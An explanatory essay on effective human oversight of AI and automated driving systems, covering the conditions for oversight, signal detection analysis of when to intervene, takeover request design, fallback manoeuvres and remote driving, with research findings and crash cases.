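A driver who understands their car perfectly can still fail to correct it because they are asleep, the brakes have failed or they would rather finish a message. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to list everything a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. They consider high-risk uses generally, from factory robots to university admissions, and start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can usually reduce risk reliably only if some action would avert the harm and the person knows about that action, can carry it out and wants to.

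### The four conditions

A person also needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone pressing a stop button with a cut wire has none, and neither does a clerk whose objections the office always ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such a button or objection a pseudo-option. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as a button that halts an entire production line. The power a person needs depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff who use admissions software may only need the ability to disregard its recommendation.

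Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide what to do. The person needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would do. A hotel guest who wakes to a fire alarm and doesn't know where the stairs are does not have epistemic access. The knowledge doesn't have to be complete, but it includes much more than how the machine works. A driver, for example, also needs to know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

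A person has self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and follow through. A night guard who has been awake for thirty hours may lack it, as may someone who is drunk, like the driver in the Philadelphia crash. Sterz and colleagues say boredom can also undermine self-control. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight becomes ineffective. But a worker who slams the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to hit a colleague still counts as self-controlled.

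Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A shop's security guard who lets friends leave with stolen goods meets the other three conditions but not this one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Someone who had no means of preventing a harm is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, although Sterz and colleagues caution that the law may define responsibility differently.

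### What helps and what hinders

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that usually affect these conditions. Some factors have identical effects and share a row here.

| Factor | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to intervene | Helps | | | |
| Adjustable system; expertise in the task | Helps | Helps | | |
| Explainability; readable inputs and outputs; preselected cases to review; forming one's own view | | Helps | | |
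| Training | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Conscientiousness; motivation; good job design | | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Accountability | | Helps | Helps | Helps or hinders |
| Exhaustion; automation bias | | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Role conflicts | | | | Hinders |
| Time pressure | Hinders | Hinders | | |

Explainability helps only with epistemic access. None of the five listed technical features (intervention options, adjustability, explainability, readable data and preselection) supports self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on the person and how their employer has organised the work. But the list is not exhaustive. It omits driver monitoring, a technical feature aimed at attention, though BlueCruise's version did it badly.

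Accountability can help or hinder oversight. People who expect to justify their decisions may watch the system more closely, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may accept an output they doubt.

Time pressure can remove both knowledge and power. A driver with only a few seconds may not work out what is happening, and meanwhile their options run out one by one. In the motorway example, the lane change and the machine's response together take 2.7 seconds, so the driver can no longer change lanes in time once the car is less than 2.7 seconds from the barrier. On a dry road, the driver then has another 0.4 seconds in which braking at about 8 m/s² would still stop the car in time. After that, they can only reduce the speed of the crash, however well they understand what is happening.

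Sterz and colleagues inferred these entries from their definitions and earlier research, and acknowledge that some need testing. The entry for explainability is too favorable, because an explanation can also hinder epistemic access. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights were less likely to notice its worst mistake.

### Why a better explanation is not enough

The case against relying on explanations alone is as follows:

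1. A person can reliably correct a system only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions before time runs out.
2. An explanation directly supplies only part of epistemic access.
3. In many real failures, the person lacks something that an explanation does not supply.
4. Therefore, improving explanations cannot by itself secure correction.

An explanation may be all that an alert driver needs if they have ten seconds to spare and cannot see why the car is requesting a takeover. The argument that explainability is not enough therefore depends on how often people lack something else, and the crashes suggest that they often do. In the seconds before their crashes, the Tempe operator and the San Antonio driver were mostly looking at screens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, for AI systems in general, explanations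 do not guarantee either real understanding or reliable intervention.

Sterz and colleagues describe what makes correction reliable, so their account allows that people sometimes prevent harm by luck, without meeting all the conditions. A frightened driver can brake without understanding anything, and a worker can lean on a stop button by accident. A harder case for their account is the train passenger who pulls the emergency handle because a door has closed on someone's coat, since this passenger needs to know almost nothing about trains. The amount of understanding a person needs depends on the intervention, and a simple, safe way to stop greatly reduces it. The first premise is therefore true of *some* understanding, but a person can often manage without knowing how the system reached its decision.

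The conditions also overlap, which makes failures hard to classify. The Tempe operator lacked epistemic access because she was looking down, but she may have been unable to keep her attention on the road or may not have cared to. Sterz and colleagues say that automation bias can be a problem of either self-control or intentions. The remedies differ, since shorter shifts might help someone who cannot concentrate but do little for someone who has decided not to. Russell's test-track drivers are even harder to classify. They knew that the steering had changed and wanted to steer well, but they still made the wrong movements. Sterz and colleagues treat competence as supporting the four conditions rather than as a fifth, so someone using the conditions as a checklist could easily forget about practice.

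Another objection is that understanding can bring about the other conditions. A worker who learns where the override switch is gains a power they could not use before. A driver who learns that the car ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph has a new reason to watch for them, and DeGuzman's trained drivers did look around more before the failures they could predict. This is the best reply to the argument, and it is why the second premise includes the word "directly". Sterz and colleagues think the dependence usually runs the other way, with self-control often coming before knowledge "but not vice versa". That seems too strong given DeGuzman's results. Still, an explanation can motivate people to pay attention only if they take it in early enough, and it cannot repair a stop button or extend the time budget.

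The third objection is that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are too vague to measure. Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is deliberate, because different jobs need different amounts of power and knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, and people could defend any design in hindsight as the best possible.

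The vagueness of these conditions matters less when looking for which one is missing, since it is usually easy to establish that a driver was asleep. Gaube and colleagues also break the conditions into narrower questions, such as whether the relevant information arrives in time and whether the overseer has permission to act. When they applied these questions to a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. However, measuring how good a supervisor is requires numbers.

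### Deciding when to step in

Even a person who meets all four conditions must keep deciding whether what they see is bad enough to step in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying these decisions with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people tell a signal from noise.

Each decision has one of four outcomes. When the system is failing, the supervisor either steps in (a hit) or does not (a miss). When it is working, they either step in needlessly (a false alarm) or leave it alone (a correct rejection). Two things determine how often each outcome occurs. One is sensitivity, or how well the person can tell a failure from normal operation. The other is response bias, which is easiest to think of as a threshold: how much evidence of trouble they want before they act. *Measuring the Human Contribution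 When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who steps in equally often whether or not the system is failing has a sensitivity of zero.

A change in accuracy could come from either sensitivity or the threshold, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot show which. Bansal's participants tended to agree with the AI more when they saw an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Greater sensitivity would have made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so the explanations had mainly moved the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the way an AI presents its advice can shift people's thresholds without changing their overall performance, and that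 expertise in the subject does not prevent this.

Sensitivity depends mostly on epistemic access. The threshold depends more on what the person stands to lose by being wrong, and therefore on their intentions and the design of their job.

### A hundred failures in a million situations

Suppose that a system handles a million situations and fails in 100 of them. Its supervisor catches 95 per cent of the failures and steps in wrongly in 1 per cent of the situations where all is well. These figures are made up, and flattering to the supervisor. The share of interventions that were necessary is

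*hits / (hits + false alarms) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 per cent*

A 1 per cent false alarm rate across 999,900 normal situations produces 9,999 false alarms. The supervisor steps in about 106 times for every failure they catch.

They could reduce the needless interventions by requiring stronger evidence before they step in. The table shows the result, assuming their sensitivity stays at about 4.0 and the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for normal situations.

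| Steps in wrongly | Failures caught | Needless interventions | Share necessary | Best threshold if a miss is this many times worse than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 120 |
| 0.005% | 54 | 54 | 50% | 6 |

To make half of their interventions necessary, the supervisor would have to let 46 of the 100 failures through.

The last column comes from a formula for the best threshold, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives:

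*threshold = (normal situations / failures) × (stakes when all is well / stakes in a failure)*

This threshold is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence must be in a failure than in normal operation. The stakes are the difference in value between responding rightly and wrongly. If the stakes were the same in a failure as in normal operation, the supervisor should act only on evidence at least 9,999 times more probable in a failure. But if a miss could kill someone and a false alarm only causes a touch on the brakes, a stakes ratio of 2,600 to 1 is easy to defend. A supervisor who is wrong 105 times out of 106 may therefore be doing the job correctly.

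### Why people stop stepping in

Each false alarm takes up the supervisor's time and may bring a complaint from a passenger or a manager, while a miss is so rare that the supervisor may never experience one. The supervisor's stakes can therefore differ from the public's, and a supervisor who learns from daily experience will tend to raise the threshold for intervening.

A shift of this kind may help explain why people in laboratory experiments miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five such experiments. In most of them, either half or 4 per cent of the brief video clips contained a hazard. When hazards were rare, a clip had to look more dangerous before people would call it a hazard. On a scale from 0 to 1, this threshold rose by 0.30 when participants were told after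 each clip whether they had been right, and by 0.13 when they were not.

People missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare, though for that quarter the effect was statistically clear only with full feedback. In one of the experiments, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference. The groups were small (16 people each), but the result fits the other evidence that knowing about a bias is not enough to remove it.

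Pressing a key after a brief clip is very different from driving, but the same problem occurs in airport security. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which hits and false alarms both fell when targets were rare, as would be expected if people needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. People also looked at fewer objects in each image, so they were searching less thoroughly too.

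The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. That would be a good trade-off for a supervisor whose misses are thousands of times worse than their false alarms.

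### When stepping in does harm

The trade-off is worse if false alarms can hurt people. In October 2018, a Waymo test vehicle was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo (2018), a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a truck. The test driver took control and started to change lanes to the right, where a motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just pulled out to overtake. The test vehicle and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

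The driver had causal power and apparently good intentions, and had noticed a real hazard. But like Gold's participants who changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, the driver did not know what was in the lane they were moving into.

Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a simulation had "confirmed that our technology would have avoided the collision", which would mean the takeover was needless. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) quotes him and comments, "Of course it would have." The scepticism is reasonable, since Waymo was testing its own product in its own simulator. But even if the car would have made some other mistake, the human made the manoeuvre that hit the motorcyclist.

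This kind of harm limits how low the threshold should go. In the example with a million situations, suppose each of the 95 failures the supervisor catches would have caused a crash. If more than about one in 105 needless interventions causes an equally bad crash, the supervisor does more harm than good.

Human intervention can do more harm than good even when the system often fails. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital AI that is right about 90 per cent of patients, where doctors alone are right about 80 per cent. Suppose that, out of 100 diagnoses, the doctors correct six of the AI's ten mistakes but also overturn nine of its 90 right answers. That leaves 87 correct diagnoses instead of 90. The article also summarises research in which adding a human tended to make an AI's decisions less accurate. It treats this as unsurprising, because people usually adopt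 an AI in the hope that it will outperform them.

### How to measure oversight

Having a human in place is poor evidence that anyone is safer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. In driving automation, a Level 3 fallback user mostly has to take over, while a Level 2 driver also has to detect errors.

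At the 2025 seminar described by Langer and colleagues, a working group suggested measures for each part of the arrangement. The right-hand column lists possible equivalents for a Level 2 car.

| What to measure | Proposed measures | In a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Whether the maker reviews crashes and takeovers |
| Overseer | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental load | Whether the driver knows the system's limits and is awake |
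| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Crashes per kilometre, with and without driver interventions |
| Support tools | Interpretability, success at detecting problems | Share of distracted drivers that the camera detects |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, coverage, agreement with protocols | Takeover time and quality |

Comparing performance with and without oversight comes closest to what Gaube and colleagues mean by effectiveness, but it is the hardest to do, because researchers cannot remove the drivers from half of the Level 2 cars on the road. After each takeover, Waymo simulates what its software would have done. This is a partial substitute, but it relies on guesses about how other road users would have reacted.

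Many tasks also lack an agreed right answer. A collision is easy to recognise, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count how many unfair decisions an overseer caught. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that such a standard can change over time, which makes it hard to show that automation bias caused an overseer's error.

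A checklist is a cheap way to assess human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum give sample items, such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about their tendency to trust the machine too much. An inspector could tick both even if the overseer has no time to reach the button. Langer, Lazar and Baum also describe a more convincing test, in which people supervise a system for a set period while researchers record which errors they catch and which correct outputs they override. They concede that this test is expensive, has to be repeated as systems and staff change, and may not carry over from one setting to another.

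Such tests are also hard to run when failures are rare. At the rate in the example above, researchers would need half a million situations to observe 50 failures, or nearly 1,400 hours at ten seconds each. Planting extra failures shortens the test, but it also makes people readier to step in than they would be on an ordinary day. If only a few failures are planted, the score is also imprecise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a hit to the hits and one failure to the total, so that someone who catches five out of five has an estimated hit rate of 92 per cent. The same person's hit rate would probably be lower after a year in which nothing went wrong.

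## How should a system hand control back?

The designers of a Level 3 car decide how early the takeover request comes, what form it takes and what the car does until somebody responds. They cannot make the driver react faster, but in the motorway example, each of these decisions affects whether the correction happens before the car reaches the barrier.

### When to ask

How early a car can issue a request depends on why it needs one. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly thirty reasons why a self-driving car might have to give up driving. They sort these by cause, but for a takeover the amount of notice matters more. Roughly, it looks like this:

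| Typical notice | Reasons on the list |
|---|---|
| Minutes | The edge of the area where the system may drive; roadworks that are already on the map |
| Seconds | Objects on the road; a bank of fog; poor lane markings |
| None | A failed sensor; a software error; loss of power |

A car that gets no warning has to issue a takeover request and start protecting itself at the same time. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend tailored time budgets only for less urgent situations. After a sudden cut-in, for example, they recommend that the car immediately issue a request or take evasive action.

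When a car gets some notice, an early request gives the driver more time but is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a car's cameras detect flashing lights ahead 100 times a year, and 20 of these mark a closed lane. If the car asks the driver to take over at 430 metres, before it can tell which lights mark a closed lane, the driver gets 13 seconds but also 80 needless requests a year. If it waits until 233 metres, when it can rule out all but five of the harmless cases, the driver gets only five needless requests a year but has just seven seconds to respond to each request.

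Splitting the request in two eases this conflict. The driver first gets a notice that a takeover is likely, and later a command to act. The notice can come before it is clear that a takeover is needed, because a driver who has only looked up from a phone loses little if the lane turns out to be open.

The gap between the two should not be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by J. Zhang and others (not the group that pooled 129 studies) in which a seven-second gap left drivers well aware of the situation and highly satisfied. With a nine-second gap, drivers paid more attention to their other task.

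### How to ask

Sound has an advantage over light because it reaches a driver who is looking at a phone. In the model based on 129 studies, an audible request shortens takeover time by about 19 per cent. Vibration in the seat can reach someone wearing headphones. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which combinations of sound, display and vibration produced faster and more reliable takeovers than single signals.

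Using one signal for several purposes can confuse people. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration that tells busy drivers about road conditions, argues that drivers are unlikely to mistake vibration alone for a takeover request, because such requests usually combine several signals. By the same reasoning, a car that vibrates to give information should not also use vibration alone as a command.

A spoken request can tell the driver what to do and why, but it takes time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eight versions of a request. The most informative was "Take over. Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you." This takes about 4.4 seconds to say, and in some trials the request came only four seconds before the roadworks. But the command comes first, so the driver can start moving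 after two words. In Azimi's experiment, nine of the 15 words in the request were about what to do after taking control.

In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested adding a smell to takeover requests. Before each request, 18 people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving in a simulator. A stationary vehicle then blocked the lane. The request was always the same beep. In some trials, an experimenter also released peppermint scent when cued, either with the beep or three seconds before it.

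| | Beep only | Scent cue with the beep | Scent cue 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 3.78 s (9 trials) | 3.18 s (11 trials) | 2.12 s (6 trials) |
| Collisions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |
| Driver recalled a scent | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 8 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 7) | 4.08 | 5.09 | 4.57 |

The early scent appears to have helped, but only two of the eight drivers in that condition recalled smelling anything. Technical faults also reduced the number of trials from the planned 54 to 33, and each arrangement used a different driving scenario. Wang and colleagues therefore decline to rank the three arrangements.

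Their practical findings are more useful. In a pilot study, people noticed the scent about three seconds after its release, which is as long as many takeovers last. The researchers had to air the room for at least five minutes before the next trial. A smell could therefore serve as an early notice at best, and the command to take over has to come from a faster signal. Drivers rated the simultaneous scent and beep as most effective, although more than half of the trials with that combination ended in a collision.

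### Is the driver ready?

Cameras and other sensors can check whether the driver is ready to respond, but each signal covers only part of this. Gaze can show that a driver isn't ready, for instance because they are looking at a phone, but the Volvo test-track crashes and BlueCruise's monitoring failures made clear that it can't confirm readiness. Posture has a narrower use in estimating how long the takeover will last. The estimate should be about a second longer if a camera detects a phone in the driver's hand.

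Azimi and colleagues tested whether signals from the body could add to this. In a simulator, 38 drivers received takeover requests for either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car in the left lane. Before the request, they either had no other task, held a conversation or did a demanding memory task. The researchers measured heart rate, the electrical conductance of the skin (which rises with sweating) and blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

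With no other task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly. Heart-rate variability showed no reliable difference overall. Drivers had about two skin responses per drive during the memory task and five with no other task, although mental effort normally increases such responses. They rated the drives with the memory task as less demanding.

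Azimi and colleagues suggest that either watching an automated car is itself a strain or drivers neglected their tasks to watch the road. They conclude that cars should combine several kinds of sensor, because someone can drive normally while under hidden strain. But on this evidence, a signal that changes while the driving stays the same doesn't help predict the driving.

The large effect of the hazard is also less surprising given that a pedestrian who stops in the road takes longer to get past than a stationary wreck, however ready the driver is. Labels in the analysis suggest that the pedestrian always came first. If so, practice may have shortened the later takeovers too.

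How a person drives just after taking over may be better evidence of readiness than hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, which Sun and colleagues describe as weak signs of a safe takeover. Their model uses half a second of this driving to estimate how badly the driver is judging distances, how strongly they react to approaching obstacles and how delayed their actions are. It then simulates the next three seconds, and repeats the process as the driver continues.

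They collected 1,312 takeovers from 41 rested young adults, who had between 4 and 10 seconds to avoid roadworks at 100 km/h. About 350 of these, more than a quarter, ended in a collision. In a test on 200 of the collisions, the model predicted 80.5 per cent at least one second ahead. A simple model that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction predicted 19.5 per cent. Because all 200 cases were collisions, these figures do not show how often the model would raise a false alarm. One second is too short to warn the driver, but automatic brakes could use it.

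Checking the driver's readiness is useful only if the result changes what the car does. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, found that Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was easy to switch on and did enough of the driving to inspire confidence, but had weak controls on how drivers used it. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 covering every model with any version of the system.

If a Level 3 car gets a poor reading, it could give the early notice sooner, slow down or prevent the driver from activating the system. The notice also tests the driver's readiness, because putting down a phone when the notice sounds probably shows more than a skin sensor could.

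### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues propose a rule for calculating the time budget for each takeover. They based it on a 2025 experiment with 57 people, aged 18 to 72, in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each person took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in a memory task. The request, three beeps and a message on the windscreen, always came seven seconds before the car would reach the site of a collision in its lane. Afterwards, drivers rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

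Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, had smaller safety margins and felt more at risk. The memory task had weaker effects than traffic density. Drivers who had five or six seconds left after their first input drove most smoothly and were most satisfied.

The time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers had six seconds left after their first input only if they responded within one. The experiment therefore compared quick responses with slow ones, and the quick ones may have come from better drivers or easier traffic. For that reason, the results don't establish that a car should always leave drivers five or six seconds after their first input. Hardly anyone could have had more than six seconds left, so the apparent levelling-off at five to six seconds is also at the edge of what the experiment could measure.

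The drivers' preferences are more informative. People who took longer to respond wanted more time, according to a line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the results:

*preferred budget = 6.14 s + 0.86 × takeover time*

For the adaptive budget, they simplified this to a rule with two cases:

*budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less*

*budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if it is longer*

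The motorway driver, who is holding a phone with other cars nearby, has a predicted takeover time of 3.25 seconds and would get 8.55 seconds. However, the rule has a step where a slower driver gets about a second less than a faster one. Someone with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while someone with 3.1 gets only 8.4. Using the fitted line directly would avoid this.

The rule's average error in matching the drivers' preferred budgets was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. This is weak support for adapting the budget, because the rule came from the same drivers' preferences and none of them drove with an adaptive budget. They also generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might have matched their preferences just as well as the rule did.

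Any such budget must also allow for wrong predictions. In the motorway example, the lane change and the machine's response need 2.7 seconds, so a buffer of 5.3 seconds lets the driver be 2.6 seconds slower than predicted. According to Liang and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz gives every driver ten seconds. In the same example, that would be enough for anyone who responds within 7.3 seconds, without the car having to predict the driver's response time.

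### Passing over the wheel

In Sun's simulator, pressing the brake immediately switched off the automation, including the steering. This is quick and easy to understand, but if a driver brakes with a phone still in their hands, nobody is steering.

The alternative is to transfer the steering gradually. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) describes a system that set how much control the driver could have, measured how much the driver was exerting, and guided the driver through forces on the steering wheel. Twenty-six people tried it in an automated vehicle.

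Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested shared steering during takeovers with 32 people in a simulator. It improved safety on average, but when another vehicle had braked suddenly, it widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. The average improvement is less reassuring if the drivers who struggle most are worse off. Zhou and colleagues suggest training people to use shared steering.

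Shared steering may be more useful in a silent failure, when a Level 2 driver should already be holding the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements with 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and participants could only steer. Under shared control, the driver and the system both applied force to the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the driver gained full control by pushing the wheel hard enough, and the system gradually resumed steering once the driver's force had stayed below that level for over a second. In every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

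Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, used less force and kept a larger time margin to the motorcyclist. Part of the faster reaction may be mechanical, because a hand resting on the wheel resists when the wheel turns, and George and colleagues counted opposing force as a reaction under shared control. That resistance could still help keep the car away from the motorcyclist. It cannot help a Level 3 driver whose hands are on a phone, but once that driver takes hold of the wheel, shared steering could support them during the half-minute or so that their steering takes to settle.

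### Who is steering?

Any of these arrangements can cause mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about what the automation is doing.

| | Driver thinks the system is steering | Driver thinks they are steering |
|---|---|---|
| **System is on** | Normal automated driving | Both steer, perhaps against each other |
| **System is off** | Nobody steers | Normal manual driving |

George's version of traded control shows how both errors could arise. A driver who swerves round a motorcyclist and then relaxes their arms for just over a second begins to hand back control, whether or not they meant to. They may meet unexpected resistance if they steer again, and the car drifts if they assume the system has resumed before it has. George and colleagues deliberately left out the warning sounds a production car might use, and recommend making it clear whether the driver or the system has control.

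A driver can also switch the system off by accident. Kröger and Brettin consider it a high priority that brushing against the controls does not end automated driving. But carmakers cannot solve this by making takeovers difficult, because a frightened driver needs them to be easy. One compromise is for the brake pedal to work immediately while the system keeps steering until the driver is holding the wheel. A distinctive sound could then confirm the change, so the driver does not have to judge it by the feel of the steering.

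### When nobody responds

If nobody takes over, the car may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually by stopping. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be high. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called minimal risk unless the car takes its surroundings into account. By that standard, braking to a halt wherever the car happens to be does not qualify.

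Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and a traffic lane usually unsafe because other vehicles approach so fast. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) towards a stationary car. If the lorry driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs 142 metres to stop. At night or round a bend, the driver may not recognise that the car is stationary until the lorry is closer than that. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated were drivers of stationary vehicles.

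Moving the car after it has stopped is also risky. It may swerve into the next lane if a fault made it stop, and other drivers may not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a system should perhaps not drive at all where it cannot stop at an acceptable risk. That would severely restrict its use on motorways with no hard shoulder.

Stopping can also cause trouble at lower speeds. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected incidents involving driverless vehicles from news reports and public records. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. In Austin in 2024, several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked the road, including a ramp. These incidents show that a stop can avoid a collision and still endanger or delay other people, although the collection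 can't establish how often this happens.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 involved Teslas standing in live lanes. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October. A lorry clipped the back of it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. In the other crash, described in Popa's (2026) *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, a Ford pickup truck hit a stationary 2020 Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, and the Tesla's driver died.

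Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. For the Florida crash, it relied on details such as the place, time and type of car. Both reports list the driver assistance as engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph. But Tesla blacked out its account of each crash, the software version and whether the system was designed for that road. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

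The public record therefore does not show whether the software stopped either car or how long the cars had been stationary. Electrek suspects that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, a known problem with Autopilot, but acknowledges that a medical emergency would also fit. Nothing published so far shows that either car was attempting a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the crashes are evidence that standing in a live lane is dangerous.

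### One handover, second by second

Suppose the roadworks in the motorway example are on the car's map, so the car can give an early notice seven seconds before the request and a time budget of ten seconds after it. From the request onwards, the car slows gently, by 1 metre per second every second. The driver keeps holding the phone despite the notice, and there are cars in the next lane.

| Time from request | If the driver responds | If the driver does not respond |
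|---|---|---|
| −7 s | 567 m from the barrier: a soft chime, and a display of the closed lane | The same |
| 0 s | 333 m: a loud beep and "Take over"; the car begins to slow | The same |
| 3.25 s | 230 m: the driver takes the wheel; the car holds its speed at 108 km/h and shares the steering | 230 m: the beep gets louder and the seat vibrates; the car continues to slow |
| 5 s | 178 m: having checked the mirrors, the driver starts to change lanes | 179 m: the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes at 3 m/s² |
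| 7.7 s | 97 m: the lane change is complete | 114 m: the car is down to 73 km/h; the driver can still take over |
| 14.4 s | The car has passed the barrier | 45 m: the car is stationary, on the hard shoulder if it could reach it |
| About 40 s | The steering has settled and the car stops assisting | The car is still stationary, with its hazard lights on |

The driver who responds could take the wheel and still wait almost five seconds for a gap in the traffic before starting the lane change.

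The hardest choice is how long the car should wait for a driver who has not responded. If takeover times follow the curve assumed earlier for dense traffic, about one driver in ten would not have responded after five seconds, though some of them would have been about to. Waiting nine seconds would give more of these drivers time to take over, but even a car that had been slowing down since the request would then have to brake at 4 m/s² to stop before the barrier. A car that had not slowed down would have to brake at nearly 17 m/s², about twice what its tyres can manage on a dry road.

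## Can the driver be replaced as the fallback?

To avoid waiting for the person in the driver's seat to take over, companies have tried giving the fallback role to someone in an office and building cars that need no human fallback. Driverless taxis in American cities combine the two. They drive and stop by themselves, but request help from remote staff when the software can't confidently choose what to do.

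### Driving a car from an office

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the car using live video from its cameras. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and the distant person only answers its questions or suggests a path. Remote driving is much more sensitive to signal delay.

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and their commands take more time to reach the car. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), signals took about 0.3 seconds to get from the vehicle to the operator over a 4G network, and commands took another 0.1 seconds to get back. If a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, these delays would add 5.6 metres to the distance the car covered while the operator reacted.

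*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of how much delay a remote driver can manage. A steady delay below 0.17 seconds has little effect, and people can adapt to one below 0.3 seconds. Between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the car is hard to handle even at low speed. Above 0.7 seconds, responding in time is nearly impossible. 5G networks help, but not consistently, with delays ranging from 0.06 to 0.26 seconds.

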